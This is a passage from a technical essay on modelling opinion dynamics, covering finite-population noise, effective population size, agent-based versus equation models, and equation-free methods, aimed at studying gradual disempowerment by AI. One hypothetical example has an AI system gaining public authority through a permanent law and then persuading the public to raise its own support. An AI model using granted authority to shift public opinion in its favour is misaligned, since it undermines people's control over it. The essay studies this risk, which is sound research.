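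If AI made values drift ten times as fast, dissent would halve about every five years. Opinions would still settle eight times as fast as values drift, so a modeller could eliminate opinions from the model with a moderate error. But a model that treated values as fixed would be wrong within a decade.

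## What is lost when a finite population is treated as infinite?

Most of the equations so far describe either an average over many runs of a simulation or a population so large that random changes cancel out. A real society is a single run with a finite number of people. Chance can move its opinions far from the average, sometimes into a state that the equation for the average never reaches.

### Noise in the standing example

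In the standing example, copying cancels out of the equation for the average but not out of the fluctuations. Each week, copying wins about Nhx(1 − x) people for the source and loses it about as many. Both counts vary by chance, and their variances add up instead of cancelling. Since each switch changes *x* by 1/N, copying gives the weekly change in *x* a variance of 2hx(1 − x)/N. The equation with noise is

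dx = [b + a/2 − (a + b)x] dt + √(2hx(1 − x)/N) dW,

where dW is a random number with mean zero and variance dt. As *N* grows, the last term vanishes and the earlier equation remains.

In the long run, the time that *x* spends near each value follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to

x^(N(b + a/2)/h − 1) · (1 − x)^(N(a/2)/h − 1).

The two parameters, N(b + a/2)/h and N(a/2)/h, have a simple meaning. They are the numbers of zealots for and against the source that would have the same effect as the source and the coin tosses. Without a source, and with *a* = 0.02 and *h* = 1, both parameters equal N/100:

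| Population *N* | Both parameters | Standard deviation of *x* | Time with at least 90% on one side | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 41% | Two humps, at the extremes |
| 100 | 1 | 0.29 | 20% | Flat |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.11 | Under 0.001% | One hump, at one half |

The average follows the same equation in all three rows and settles at 0.5. With 50 people, however, 0.5 is the least likely state, and the population is often near consensus on one side or the other. Larger populations have smaller swings, but the swings are no slower, because the correlation between present and later values of *x* halves in about 35 weeks for any *N*.

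A source with *b* = 0.02 raises the average to 0.75 for any *N*. But its opponents hold a majority 18% of the time in a population of 50 and 0.05% of the time in a population of 1,000.

The beta distribution leaves out the noise from the source and from the coin tosses. In a large population, the true variance is higher than the beta distribution's by a fraction (*a* + *b*)/*h*. The difference is 2% in the table but 40% when *a* and *b* are 0.02 and *h* is 0.1, so the approximation suits populations that mostly copy.

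### Are real populations too large for this to matter?

With the rates in the table, a well-mixed country of ten million would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. An obvious objection is that noise this small can be ignored.

The objection assumes that everyone has the same influence. Let wᵢ be the share of all copying that is directed at person *i*. When that person changes sides, the opinions available to copy shift by wᵢ instead of 1/N. Adding up the variances gives an effective population size of

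N_eff = 1/Σwᵢ²,

which replaces *N* in the noise term. If everyone is copied equally, N_eff equals *N*.

In the voter model on a network, people are copied in proportion to their number of contacts *k*, so the formula becomes N_eff = Nm²/⟨k²⟩, where *m* is the average number of contacts and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Sood and Redner derived this from the time a population takes to reach consensus. Carro and colleagues found the same correction, to a first approximation, in the noisy voter model. Two humps appear in that model when N_eff is below 2h/a. In the earlier population, where a tenth of the people have 45 contacts and the rest have 5, N_eff is 0.36N, so the two humps disappear at 278 people instead of 100.

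More extreme inequality in the number of contacts has a larger effect. Suppose the share of people with *k* contacts falls in proportion to k^(−ν). If ν is above 3, N_eff grows in proportion to *N*, but if ν is between 2 and 3, it grows only as N^((2ν−4)/(ν−1)). For ν = 2.5, the predicted exponent is 2/3, and Sood and Redner's simulations gave about 0.67. Ignoring a constant factor, a population of 100 million would fluctuate like one of about 215,000. In one simulation by Sood and colleagues, 200,000 agents on this kind of network reached consensus after 1,742 time steps. A well-mixed population of that size would need about 139,000 steps on average from an even split.

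These formulas assume that contacts can copy each other. On many platforms, people follow accounts that don't follow them back, and *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) describes consensus times on such networks as poorly understood when some people have far more contacts than others. Simple cases are still easy to calculate. If a tenth of all copying is from one shared feed, and the feed picks up opinions at random from the public, N_eff is about 100 even in a country of millions. A feed that never changes its position doesn't add this random noise, and its influence belongs in *b*.

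A large population can also fluctuate as much as a small one if its members move in blocs. Alfarano, Milaković and Raddant (2011), in *A Note on Institutional Hierarchy and Volatility in Financial Markets*, simulated 500 fund managers who copy one another, each with an average of 1,000 investors who copy that manager's choices. If all managers have equal followings, the 500,000 investors fluctuate exactly as much as the 500 managers. Unequal followings make the fluctuations larger. If one manager has nearly all the investors, the whole market switches sides when that manager does.

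Earlier work on herding in markets seems to contradict the importance of hubs. Alfarano and Milaković (2007), in *Should Network Structure Matter in Agent-Based Finance?*, found that the size of the fluctuations depends only on the average number of contacts relative to the size of the population. In their simulations of up to about 5,000 agents, the variance shrank as the network grew when agents had ten contacts on average, with or without hubs. It stayed constant only when each pair of agents had a fixed chance of being linked, so that the number of contacts grew with the population. Such growth is implausible for friendships, since someone with 30 close contacts would need 9,000 after moving to a city 300 times as large.

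The two results don't conflict, because the models use different copying rules. In Alfarano and Milaković's model, every contact adds to the rate at which a person copies, so hubs copy others more often as well as being copied more often. In the standing example, everyone copies at the same rate, and a hub that changes its mind can lead many others to change theirs. If a platform lets people react to ten times as many others, *h* rises tenfold under Alfarano and Milaković's rule, and this has the same effect on the noise as dividing the population by ten.

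Independent people reduce the fluctuations. Alfarano and Milaković added agents who ignored everyone else but could be copied, and a few were enough to stabilise the rest. In their approximation, *M* independent agents raise both parameters of the beta distribution by *M*/2, whatever the population size. Ten such agents turn a flat distribution into one with a clear central hump. A country with many stubborn or independent-minded people is therefore unlikely to swing between near-consensus states through copying alone.

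The case for including noise is stronger for small groups with a lot of power. Kulveit and colleagues list the beliefs of political elites among the ways culture affects the state. A legislature of 500 members with the rates in the table would have a standard deviation of 0.15, enough to change its majority regularly. The case is also stronger for news that reaches everyone at once, because the noise it causes doesn't shrink as *N* grows.

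### Small camps and finite numbers

In bounded confidence models, people ignore opinions that are too far from their own. If opinions start out evenly spread, people near an extreme listen mostly to people with less extreme opinions, so they drift inwards and gather into a large camp. A few of them happen to have no conversations during this time, and the camp may move out of their range before they talk to anyone, leaving them as a small camp of their own. If people never change their opinions independently, the small camp lasts forever because nobody outside it is close enough to influence it.

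Eli Ben-Naim, Paul Krapivsky and Sidney Redner found such camps in 2003 by solving an equation for the density of opinions. The Boltzmann-type equation can also represent them, because it includes people who have had few conversations. The Fokker–Planck equation assumes many conversations with tiny effects, which average out differences in luck, so it can fail to represent camps that form this way. The mean and variance are of little use for detecting these camps, because a camp of one person in 10,000, at a distance of 1 from everybody else, adds only 0.0001 to the variance.

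A density equation can predict a camp smaller than one person. If it predicts a camp of one in 10,000 people, that camp would average 0.1 members in a population of 1,000, and about nine in ten simulation runs would have no such camp. In a population of 100,000, the camp would have about ten members. All ten could still leave if they occasionally changed their minds independently, whereas the density would shrink without reaching zero.

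Treating a finite population as infinite can also reverse a model's main prediction. Toral and Tessone (2007), in *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation*, studied a version of Axelrod's model of culture in which agents sometimes change a trait at random. On a square grid, many separate cultures persist if the rate of these changes is above a critical value, and otherwise one culture takes over. The critical value falls in proportion to 1/(N ln N), where N is the number of agents. It is zero in an infinite population, so any rate of random change would preserve many cultures. In a finite population, the same rate may be too low to stop one culture from taking over.

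Toral and Tessone found a similar effect in a model by Serge Galam, where small groups discuss an issue, adopt the majority's view, and settle ties in favour of the status quo. When groups form among neighbours on a grid, the status quo needs a minimum level of initial support to win, and this minimum falls roughly ninefold when the population grows 100-fold. Assuming an infinite population would lead to the conclusion that the status quo always wins.

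### Switching between stable majorities

With ordinary copying, a larger population has smaller swings. If it takes two contacts to change someone's mind, a larger population has swings of the same size but much less often. With *a* = 0.02, *h* = 0.1 and no source, this rule has stable majorities at 0.89 and 0.11. To switch, the population has to cross the even split, and on the way there each step back is more likely than a step forward. The number of unlikely steps grows with *N* and their probabilities multiply, so the average wait grows exponentially:

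average wait ≈ 196 · e^(0.0766N) weeks.

| Effective population size | Average wait for a switch |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 170 years |
| 100 | About 8,000 years |
| 200 | About 17 million years |

Every 30 additional people make the wait for a switch about ten times as long. The equation without noise predicts no switch for any *N*, because its rate of change is zero at each stable majority and any small departure shrinks.

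This would make switches irrelevant for a whole country if the rates never changed. But the wait can shorten as the source grows stronger. With *h* = 1 and *a* = 0.02, the state of low agreement with the source disappears when *b* reaches about 0.118. For an effective population of 1,000, the wait to leave that state is roughly 200,000 years at *b* = 0.1, but only a few years at *b* = 0.115. Chance can therefore carry opinions to 99% agreement with the source before it reaches that value of *b*. Peralta and Toral note that finite-size effects can matter even in extremely large systems close to a critical point.

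Population size also affects how well people follow a source that keeps changing its message. Toral and Tessone describe an advertiser whose influence is greatest in a population of intermediate size. The waiting times suggest that this is because a small population switches opinion at random whatever the advertiser does, while a very large one keeps its opinion. At intermediate sizes, the advertiser's push is enough to trigger a switch.

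### Finding the routes

When a population has several stable states, a modeller can use transition path theory to find which groups switch first and how long the switch takes. The theory was developed for rare events such as protein folding. The modeller chooses a starting set of states *A* and a target set *B*, such as large majorities against and for the source. The main quantity is the committor, the probability that a population in a given state will reach *B* before it returns to *A*. It is 0 in *A* and 1 in *B*, and elsewhere it equals the average committor of the states that could come next.

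A random system has no strict point of no return. States with a committor near one half take its place, such as the even split in the model with two equal majorities. A second committor gives the probability that the population was in *A* more recently than in *B*. To find how often a successful transition uses a particular step, the modeller multiplies the time spent in the state before the step, the probability of the step, the second committor before it and the first committor after it. Adding up these products gives the frequency of transitions and the share that takes each route.

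Helfmann and colleagues applied the theory to three small artificial populations. In two of them, each agent is either active, for example in a riot, or inactive. Agents tend to follow the majority of their contacts, as in the simulation described earlier, but occasionally switch at random. In the third, agents have separate opinions and behaviours. Helfmann and colleagues used simulations to estimate the probabilities of moving between groups of similar states, so they didn't need a closed equation.

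| Population | Transition studied | Average time between transitions | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents in two blocks | From at most 2 active to at least 8 | 256 steps | Block 1 switches first in 53% of transitions, block 2 in 41% |
| 95 agents in four blocks, linked in a ring | From at most 25% active to at least 75% | 627 steps | The switch spreads from one block to its neighbours |
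| 40 agents in two blocks, with opinions and behaviour | From at most 20% green opinion and behaviour to at least 80% | Not given | Opinions usually change in both blocks before behaviour does |

The transitions themselves took about 19 steps in the first population and 79 in the second, much less than the waits between them. In the ring, the most self-contained block was the most likely to switch first, because it had the fewest outside contacts keeping it from switching. The smallest block, which had the largest proportion of outside contacts, was usually the last to switch. If it switched first, its neighbours tended to make it switch back.

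In the third population, "green" stands for a climate-friendly choice. People adopt green behaviour more readily when green opinions are common, but they drop green opinions more readily once most people behave that way, since the problem seems to be taken care of. Support for a measure can therefore fade because the measure is working, and the population's opinions and behaviour cycle.

These routes are another reason to track each block separately in a reduced model of culture, because the total doesn't show where a switch started or which block it is likely to reach next. However, Helfmann and colleagues chose populations with clear blocks and did not fit the models to data. They also warn that the agents whose activity best predicts a switch don't necessarily cause it.

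### Responses that cannot be undone

A rare fluctuation in opinion does little lasting harm if the economy and the state return to normal when opinions do, but it can do lasting harm if the state makes a permanent decision during the fluctuation.

In the first table's population with an effective size of 1,000, support for giving an AI system some public authority averages 50% before there is any source. A law granting that authority passes when support reaches 75%. Support is above that level only about 0.9% of the time, so a law that lapsed whenever support fell below 75% would rarely be in force. But support first reaches 75% after about 19 years on average, so a permanent law is likely to be in force within a few decades. If the authority then lets the system persuade people at a rate of *b* = 0.06, average support settles at 87.5%. In the equation without noise, support stays at 50%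 and the law never passes. For an effective population of 10,000, the prediction that the law never passes would be right in practice.

There are three ways to keep such events in a small model:

- **A noise term.** The modeller adds the random term to the equation for *x*, with N_eff in place of *N*, and checks at each step whether *x* has crossed the threshold. This works well for ordinary fluctuations like those in the example. It can give the wrong frequency for very rare switches, because *N* multiplies any error in the exponent.
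- **A jump process.** When opinions stay near one of two majorities, the model can record the current majority and let it switch at random at a given rate. If the average wait is 200 years, the chance of a switch within 20 years is about 10%.
- **An ensemble.** The modeller runs either kind of random model many times and reports how often the permanent change occurred. The average over the runs is not enough, since it may describe none of them.

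A few hundred runs are enough to estimate a chance of one in ten, but much rarer events need special numerical methods. In a coupled model, the switching rate of a jump process has to depend on the economic and political variables. The waiting time falls from 200,000 years to a few years as the source gains strength, and a constant rate would not capture this.

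## How far do agent-based and differential-equation models disagree in direct comparisons?

The most direct test of a reduction is to run an agent-based model and its equations with the same parameters and compare the results. One of the most thorough such comparisons concerns an infectious disease. Its results on speed and size apply only partly to opinions, but the problem it found with fitting small models to data applies to any model of culture.

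### One epidemic in two forms

Rahmandad and Sterman (2008), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, modelled an outbreak among 200 people. Their equations are a version of the SEIR model, which sorts people into four groups: susceptible (*S*), exposed (*E*, infected but without symptoms), infectious with symptoms (*I*), and removed (*R*, recovered or dead). With time in days,

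dS/dt = −f
dE/dt = f − E/15
dI/dt = E/15 − I/15
dR/dt = I/15,

where new infections per day are f = (0.2E + 0.075I) · S/200. Exposed people infect more people per day because they feel well and meet more of them. The factor S/200 comes from the mean-field approximation. At the start, each case infects 4.125 others on average, a number called the basic reproduction number, R₀.

The agent-based version follows each person and uses the same average rates. Rahmandad and Sterman ran it on five networks:

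- fully connected, where everyone can meet everyone;
- random;
- scale-free, where a few hubs have many links;
- small-world, where most links join neighbours on a ring and about 5% lead to random people;
- a ring lattice, where people meet only the five nearest neighbours on each side.

All the networks but the first have about ten links per agent. The agents were either identical or varied in sociability, and when they varied, those with more links also had more contacts. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs, with identical agents first and varied agents second.

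| | Day of the peak | Ill at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 48 | 27.1% | 98% |
| Fully connected | 49.8 / 44.9 | 29.1% / 27.1% | 97% / 90% |
| Random | 52.8 / 49.5 | 26.5% / 25.1% | 92% / 86% |
| Scale-free | 60.6 / 43.6 | 24.6% / 23.9% | 92% / 80% |
| Small-world | 86.5 / 83.6 | 18.1% / 16.5% | 92% / 83% |
| Ring lattice | 84.4 / 75.2 | 9.3% / 8.5% | 65% / 51% |

Clustering slows the disease because an infected person's contacts also know each other. Once some of them catch it, they and the person who infected them keep meeting the same people, many of whom already have it. Meetings between infected people produce no new cases, even while most of the population is still susceptible.

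When contact rates vary, the outbreak peaks earlier because the most sociable people catch the disease early and pass it on quickly. They also recover early, and the people still susceptible have fewer contacts on average, so more people are still uninfected when the outbreak ends.

In 2% to 7% of the runs, depending on the network, the outbreak died out before it reached a tenth of the population. The equations cannot produce this outcome because they always generate an epidemic when R₀ is above 1.

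### Are the differences large enough to matter?

Rahmandad and Sterman compare these differences with the variation between runs of the agent-based model. In the scale-free network with varied agents, infections peak on average four days earlier than in the equations. But the peak falls between day 4 and day 75 in 95% of runs, and a health official has to prepare for that whole range. The equations' peak day lies within the agent-based model's 95% range in all ten conditions, their peak size in six, and their total number of infections in three.

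This standard is lenient, because when runs vary widely, almost any prediction falls within their range. The equations meet it on the ring lattice with identical agents, even though they predict that 98% of people catch the disease and the agent-based runs average 65%.

Whether the equations meet this standard also depends on population size. With 50 people, their peak size was within the range in every condition, but with 800 it was outside the range for both clustered networks. In the small-world network, the equations predicted a peak of 27%, while the agents averaged 19%. Random variation shrinks as a population grows, but the error from ignoring clustering did not. For the opinions of a whole country, the size of the systematic error is therefore a better guide than whether the equations fall within the range, unless a few hubs keep the effective population small.

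### A good fit with the wrong parameters

Modellers seldom know the rates at which individuals infect or persuade each other, so they usually adjust a model's parameters until it reproduces the totals they can observe. Rahmandad and Sterman imitated this practice by treating 200 agent-based runs from each condition as if they were real outbreaks. They fitted the differential equations to each run by adjusting the incubation time and how infectious people were with and without symptoms. The equations fit the runs closely in every condition, and even on the ring lattice the median R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) was above 0.98.

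The fitted parameters were nevertheless wrong, which mattered when behaviour changed. In a second test, Rahmandad and Sterman had people cut their contacts by up to 85% as the number of cases rose from two to ten. The fitted equations often predicted the result poorly. Each cell again lists identical agents first.

| | Fitted R₀ (original value 4.125) | Infected after contact cuts, agents | Infected after contact cuts, fitted equations |
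|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4.21 / 2.96 | 21.5% / 24.9% | 21.2% / 10.5% |
| Random | 3.10 / 2.54 | 15.7% / 20.1% | 11.1% / 7.5% |
| Scale-free | 3.15 / 2.27 | 14.8% / 24.7% | 11.2% / 6.1% |
| Small-world | 3.35 / 2.54 | 11.2% / 11.7% | 13.5% / 8.3% |
| Ring lattice | 1.61 / 1.35 | 10.2% / 9.9% | 6.4% / 4.7% |

The bias arises because, in the equations, the share of people ever infected, *F*, determines R₀:

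R₀ = −ln(1 − F)/F.

In the differential-equation model, R₀ must be about 4.1 if 98.3% of people catch the disease, and 2.0 if 80% do. The equations contain no clusters or hubs that could explain why some people escaped infection, so fitting them lowers the estimated infectiousness instead. For the scale-free network with varied agents, fitting also shortened the estimated incubation time from 15 days to less than four.

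In that network, the contact cuts left 25% of the agents infected, but the fitted equations predicted 6%. A likely reason is that the cuts come early, while the hubs are still spreading the disease quickly, whereas the fitted R₀ reflects an epidemic that slowed after the hubs had recovered. Equations with the original, unfitted rates came much closer, at 19%. In the clustered networks, however, the fitted equations predicted the total better.

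The standing example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose nobody copies, *a* is 0.02, half of the population never hears the source, and the other half hears it at *b* = 0.04. Starting from an even split, agreement rises to 0.667. A single equation with *a* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.02 produces exactly the same curve, so the fit is perfect, but people appear to reconsider independently twice as often as they do. The error shows only when something changes:

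| Change | Two groups | Fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| The existing audience hears the source twice as often | 0.70 agree | 0.75 agree |
| The source reaches the other half too | 0.83 agree | 0.75 agree |
| The source shuts down | Half its effect is gone after 35 weeks | Half its effect is gone after 17 weeks |

The first two changes both double average exposure, so the fitted equation gives the same prediction for both. It also shows recovery as twice as fast as it is. More data on average opinion from before the change would not reveal the problem.

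*Inferring contact network characteristics from epidemic data via compact mean-field models* (2025) found a related bias when it fitted equations that assumed too little variation in people's numbers of contacts. In some scenarios, the mean squared error of an estimated parameter was 10 to more than 100 times as large as with the right assumption. Fixing another parameter in advance reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Agent-based Dynamics of a SPAHR Opioid Model on Social Network Structures* (2022) found no reasonable match between equations for opioid use and an agent-based version, even after adjusting all the parameters that depended on the network.

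Estimates can be biased even when the model is correct. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) generated data from an opinion model, then tried to recover its two parameters using a record of every interaction. With enough data, they accurately estimated how far apart two people's opinions can be before they stop influencing each other, but they still overestimated how far people move in each conversation. When they estimated both parameters together, they found several possible solutions for some parameter values.

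Predicting cases that were not used in fitting is a stricter test of a model than fitting data well. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on about 10,000 groups of AI agents, each typically made up of 32 language models that exchanged messages about mathematical or political questions. A compact model of social pressure predicted how opinions changed on new questions and on types of network it had not been fitted to. However, the model represents every agent and every link, so a new network only changes its input. The result supports using simple rules for individuals, but it doesn't show that a single equation can describe the group.

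### From diseases to opinions

Rahmandad and Sterman expect their results to inform models of rumours, new products and financial panics, but they leave the differences between these and disease to later work. Two of those differences matter for culture.

Varied contact rates make opinions spread faster at first, as they do diseases, but they need not reduce the total number of people reached. In the SEIR model, they reduce the total because hubs recover and stop spreading the disease. With opinions, people can change their minds again, and a well-connected person who adopts the source's position may keep it for years, during which others can copy it. This is why concentrating the source on the best-connected tenth raised agreement in the earlier example.

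People may also need to hear an unfamiliar view from several contacts before they adopt it, so clustering can help it spread. Suppose people adopt a view once two of their contacts hold it. On a ring where everyone knows the two nearest people on each side, two neighbours who adopt the view are both contacts of the next person along, so it can spread around the ring. In a random network of 10,000 people with an average of four contacts, the expected number of people who know both of the first two adopters is only 0.0016, so the view almost certainly spreads no further. Clustering can slow a disease, however, because repeated contact within a cluster does little to spread it further. A modeller who copies a correction for clustering from epidemiology could therefore move the result in the wrong direction.

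### Comparisons on behaviour and opinions

Edwards, Huet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparing an individual-based model of behaviour diffusion with its mean field aggregate*, studied a choice that people can reverse. Each of 100 agents chooses between behaviours A and B, for example watering a garden sparingly or generously. A behaviour becomes more appealing as more neighbours practise it, and a neighbour practising A counts one and a half times as much as one practising B. A parameter β sets how strongly this appeal affects the choice. Agents choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the more appealing behaviour when β is high.

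The equations assume that everyone has the same number of neighbours, drawn at random from the population. At β = 0.15, they have one stable state, with about 68% choosing A, and closely follow the average of 150 agent-based runs. At β = 0.6, they have two stable states, near 0% and 100%. If 23% choose A at the start, both models end near 100%, but the equations get there faster. If 15% choose A at the start, the share falls to 0% in the equations but still rises towards 100% in the average of the agent-based runs.

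Edwards and colleagues suggest that chance lets the agents escape from the state near 0%, whereas the solution of the equations stays there. This is plausible with only 100 agents, but in a much larger population escape could take too long to matter.

Chance explained only part of the disagreement. Huet, Edwards and Deffuant (2007), in *Taking into Account the Variations of Neighbourhood Sizes in the Mean-Field Approximation*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 agents and asked what initial share A needs to take over. Equations with a fixed number of neighbours gave a good answer in 55% of cases, and equations that let the number vary, as it does in a random network, did so in 85%. Most of the cases came from difficult settings, where the two sets of equations disagreed, so both percentages probably understate how well the equations do in general.

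The remaining errors had two causes. One was that chance could end a weakly stable state, even among 10,000 agents. In one setting, with an average of five neighbours, A started at 4%. It settled at 1.7% in the equations, but always reached 100% eventually in the agent-based model, sometimes after a long wait.

The other error came from people with no neighbours. In a random network where people have three neighbours on average, about 5% have none, and these people choose at random. Nobody sees their choices in the agent-based model, but the equations include them in what everyone sees. This was enough to make the whole population choose A in the equations, while the share choosing A in the agent-based model stayed near zero.

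Later work on opinions also gives mixed results. Fennell, Burke and colleagues (2020) report that existing mean-field equations for a bounded confidence model miss the effect of the network, and they derive a version that groups people by number of contacts or by community. *Long-Time and Short-Time Dynamics in a Weighted-Median Opinion Model on Networks* (2024) found that when people give their own opinion a weight of 0.9, the equations predict eventual complete agreement, while the simulated agents keep some variety. The error was much smaller with a weight of 0.1. In the model in *Affective Polarization on Small-World and Scale-Free Networks* (2026), people imitate friends and try to differ from enemies. Its equations and simulations broadly agreed in the settings compared, though less closely in one.

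### Detail or feedback?

Modellers have limited time, money and attention, so Rahmandad and Sterman argue that effort spent describing individuals often leaves less for describing feedback, which can matter more. In their differential-equation model, cutting contacts reduced the share ever infected from 98% to 19%, a larger change than any of the networks caused. Uncertainty about the disease also had an effect comparable to the network's. Varying R₀ from 3 to 6, the estimated range for smallpox, moved the peak from day 64 to day 36.

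They also recount a dispute over how to respond to a smallpox attack. In 2002, Edward Kaplan, David Craft and Lawrence Wein modeled a city of 10 million with differential equations and concluded that officials should vaccinate everyone. Elizabeth Halloran and colleagues used an agent-based model of 2,000 people and favored vaccinating only the contacts of infected people. Halloran's group attributed the disagreement to the equations' assumption that everyone mixes with everyone else. Kaplan and Wein then put Halloran's parameters, including the population, the vaccination rates and the size of the attack, into their own equations and closely reproduced the agent-based results. Although they were defending their own model, their test is strong evidence that the opposite conclusions came from different inputs rather than from aggregation.

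The argument favours a small model of culture for gradual disempowerment, because the hypothesis is about feedback between culture, the economy and the state. A detailed network of opinions with a fixed economy would leave out this main mechanism. But the contact cuts were also a feedback, and the fitted equations made some of their worst errors when the cuts were switched on. A disempowerment model would have the same problem if its rates were estimated from years when AI had little influence and then used to predict what happens when AI has a lot.

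Modellers can reduce this risk without simulating every person. Rahmandad and Sterman suggest dividing the population in the equations into more groups and using agent-based runs to choose the divisions. In the running example, two groups are enough to distinguish a source that speaks more often from one that reaches new people. Modellers should also compare the small and detailed opinion models with the economic and political feedback switched on, because a close match without that feedback is weak evidence of how the small model will respond to it.

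## What can be done when no closed equation can be derived?

Deriving a closed equation requires rules that a modeller can average by hand. This averaging may be impossible if simulated people weigh tastes, prices and news at once, or if each agent is a language model. The aggregates may still follow a closed equation, even if nobody can derive it. The modeller can then get the missing rates of change from the simulation, either by running it whenever the larger model needs a rate or by fitting an equation to its output in advance.

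### Simulating in short bursts

Ioannis Kevrekidis and his co-workers developed equation-free computation, which runs the simulation on demand. It is a loop:

1. Choose the aggregates, such as the share *x* who agree with the source.
2. Build an artificial population whose aggregates have the current values.
3. Run the agent-based model for a short time.
4. Measure the aggregates again and calculate their rate of change.
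5. Use this rate to jump much further ahead, or to search for values at which it is zero. Then return to step 2.

In the standing example with *a* and *b* at 0.02, suppose 60% of people agree with the source. After a two-week burst of simulation, agreement averages 61.2% and is growing by 0.55 percentage points a week. Extending that growth for another eight weeks gives 65.6%, compared with 64.9% from simulating all ten weeks.

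However, one run is not enough, because in a population of 1,000 with *h* = 0.1, chance typically moves agreement by about 0.8 points in a week, more than the growth itself. Averaging about 200 runs reduces the error to a tenth of the growth.

The modeller can search for an equilibrium with Newton's method, which starts from a guess, measures how the outcome of a simulation burst changes when the guess changes slightly, and uses the result to improve the guess. The method can also find unstable equilibria, which an ordinary simulation moves away from. Under the rule that it takes two contacts to change someone's mind, the even split can be an unstable equilibrium, and its position shows how far opinion must be pushed to turn one majority into the other.

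### Letting unobserved detail settle

Many populations have the same aggregates, and the modeller has to pick one in step 2. Suppose each person has four contacts and the modeller assigns opinions at random. Contacts then disagree as often as strangers do, whereas after a history of copying they would disagree about a third less often. Under the two-contact rule, a rate measured straight after step 2 would therefore make the push towards the majority more than twice as strong as it should be.

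The remedy is a healing step, in which the modeller runs the simulation for a while before measuring, so that the details adjust to the aggregates. With ordinary copying at *h* = 0.1, half of the excess disagreement between contacts disappears in about three weeks.

Healing works only if the details settle faster than the aggregates move. To test this, the modeller can build two very different populations with the same aggregates, such as the two earlier ones with unequal exposure to the source. In both, 60% agree, but agreement is concentrated in the exposed half in one and in the unexposed half in the other. At first, growth differs by 0.8 points a week between them. The table shows what remains after ten weeks:

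| Copying rate *h* | Difference in growth, points a week | Difference in agreement, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 5 |

Without copying, no healing time works, because the gap between the halves changes about as slowly as *x* does. The modeller can infer from such a failure that an aggregate is missing, in this case the agreement in each half.

### Consumers who lock themselves in

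Avitabile, Hoyle and Samaey (2014), in *Noise Reduction in Coarse Bifurcation Analysis of Stochastic Agent-Based Models*, applied the loop to consumers who repeatedly choose between two products. Each consumer calculates

(1 − λ)q + λ(2U − 1)

and is likely to buy product 1 if the result is positive. Here *q* is how much better the consumer thinks product 1 is, on a scale from −1 to 1. *U* is the share who bought product 1 last time, and λ is the weight on other people's choices. The aggregate is *U*, the average purchase.

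If everyone's taste comes from the same distribution, we can derive an approximate equation for *U* by hand for a very large population. With equally good products and the spread of tastes used in the simulations, the formula from Avitabile and colleagues gives a threshold at an average λ of about 0.23. Purchases settle at an even split below this threshold, but above it the even split is unstable and one product takes over. When λ is high, about half of all consumers end up repeatedly buying a product they consider worse.

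The derivation by hand no longer worked when the consumers formed two factions with opposite tastes. Avitabile and colleagues therefore lined up 40 agents from the strongest supporters of one product to the strongest supporters of the other. They averaged the purchases at each position over 50,000 runs and used these 40 averages as their aggregates. If few people are moderate, each faction keeps buying its own product. When taste changes gradually enough along the line, this arrangement becomes unstable. This happens at a bifurcation, a point where the number or stability of resting states changes. Most of the population then buys the same product, though pockets of resistance remain. Until that point, each product's overall share is 50%, so the level of the average purchase can't be used to predict the change.

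Random variation between runs was the main technical obstacle. Newton's method compares simulation bursts from two nearly equal starting values and divides the difference in results by the tiny gap between those values, which magnifies any random difference. Avitabile and colleagues used the same runs for both starting values, weighting them so that the weighted average matched each starting value exactly. With 40 agents, 100 weighted runs gave a smooth result, while 10,000 unweighted runs were still too noisy. The number of weighted runs needed grew in proportion to the number of agents.

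The length of the bursts, usually 20 steps, also determines what counts as an equilibrium. In a simulation of 40 agents, random fluctuations moved runs from one locked-in state to the other over about 100,000 steps, so these states are stable only on shorter time scales.

### Learning an equation from simulations

A modeller who needs the rates very often can instead fit an equation once. Niemann, Klus and Schütte do this in *Data-driven model reduction of agent-based systems using the Koopman generator* (2020). They start many short simulations from each of many values of the aggregates. The average change gives the drift, the predictable part of the movement, and the average squared change gives the strength of the noise. They then choose candidate terms, such as *x*, *x*² and *x*³, and find the coefficients that fit best.

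The Koopman generator is an operator that turns any function of the aggregates into its expected rate of change. Applying it to *x* gives the drift, and applying it to *x*² gives 2*x* times the drift plus the strength of the noise. If each change of mind under the agent-based model's rules involves at most *p* people, the list of terms only needs powers of *x* up to *p* + 1. The two-contact rule involves three people, so its list would end at *x*⁴.

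Niemann and colleagues tested the method on a noisy voter model with three opinions. With 5,000 well-mixed agents, the fitted equation had almost the same average and standard deviation over time as the equation known from theory. The number of agents mattered much more than the number of runs from each starting point, and with only 10 agents, extra runs did not help.

The fit could recover the differences between copying rates in opposite directions, but not each rate separately. In the running example, copying cancels out of the drift entirely, so even a perfect fit, 0.03 − 0.04*x*, contains no information about *h*. This would matter if the source later reached only part of the population, because *h* would then affect the average.

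Fitted equations could also be inaccurate when the network was incomplete. For 500 agents with about 50 contacts each, an equation fitted to the overall shares predicted well at first and then less accurately, though still better than the well-mixed equation. For two clusters of 50 agents, Niemann and colleagues tracked the shares in each cluster. The fitted equation agreed with a theoretical one when a fifth of the possible ties between the clusters existed, but agreed only briefly when 1% did.

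Sparse regression fits a similar list of terms but penalises large coefficients, which sets most of them to zero and leaves an equation short enough to read. It also works on observed statistics, though these supply far less data than a simulation. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (Roman, Soloviy and Kubeczko, 2026) fits ten European indicators, including policy, finance and wellbeing, from 2005 to 2025. If the data are yearly, each indicator has at most 21 values, while ten variables have 65 possible linear and quadratic terms. Roman and colleagues caution against reading individual coefficients as precise causal estimates and do not offer the model as a forecast.

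### Emulating results or learning rates of change

An emulator is a statistical model of a simulation's results. The modeller runs the simulation for some parameter settings and trains a neural network or a Gaussian process to predict the results for others. A Gaussian process interpolates between known points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An emulator of the standing example might take *a*, *b* and *h* and return the share who agree after ten years.

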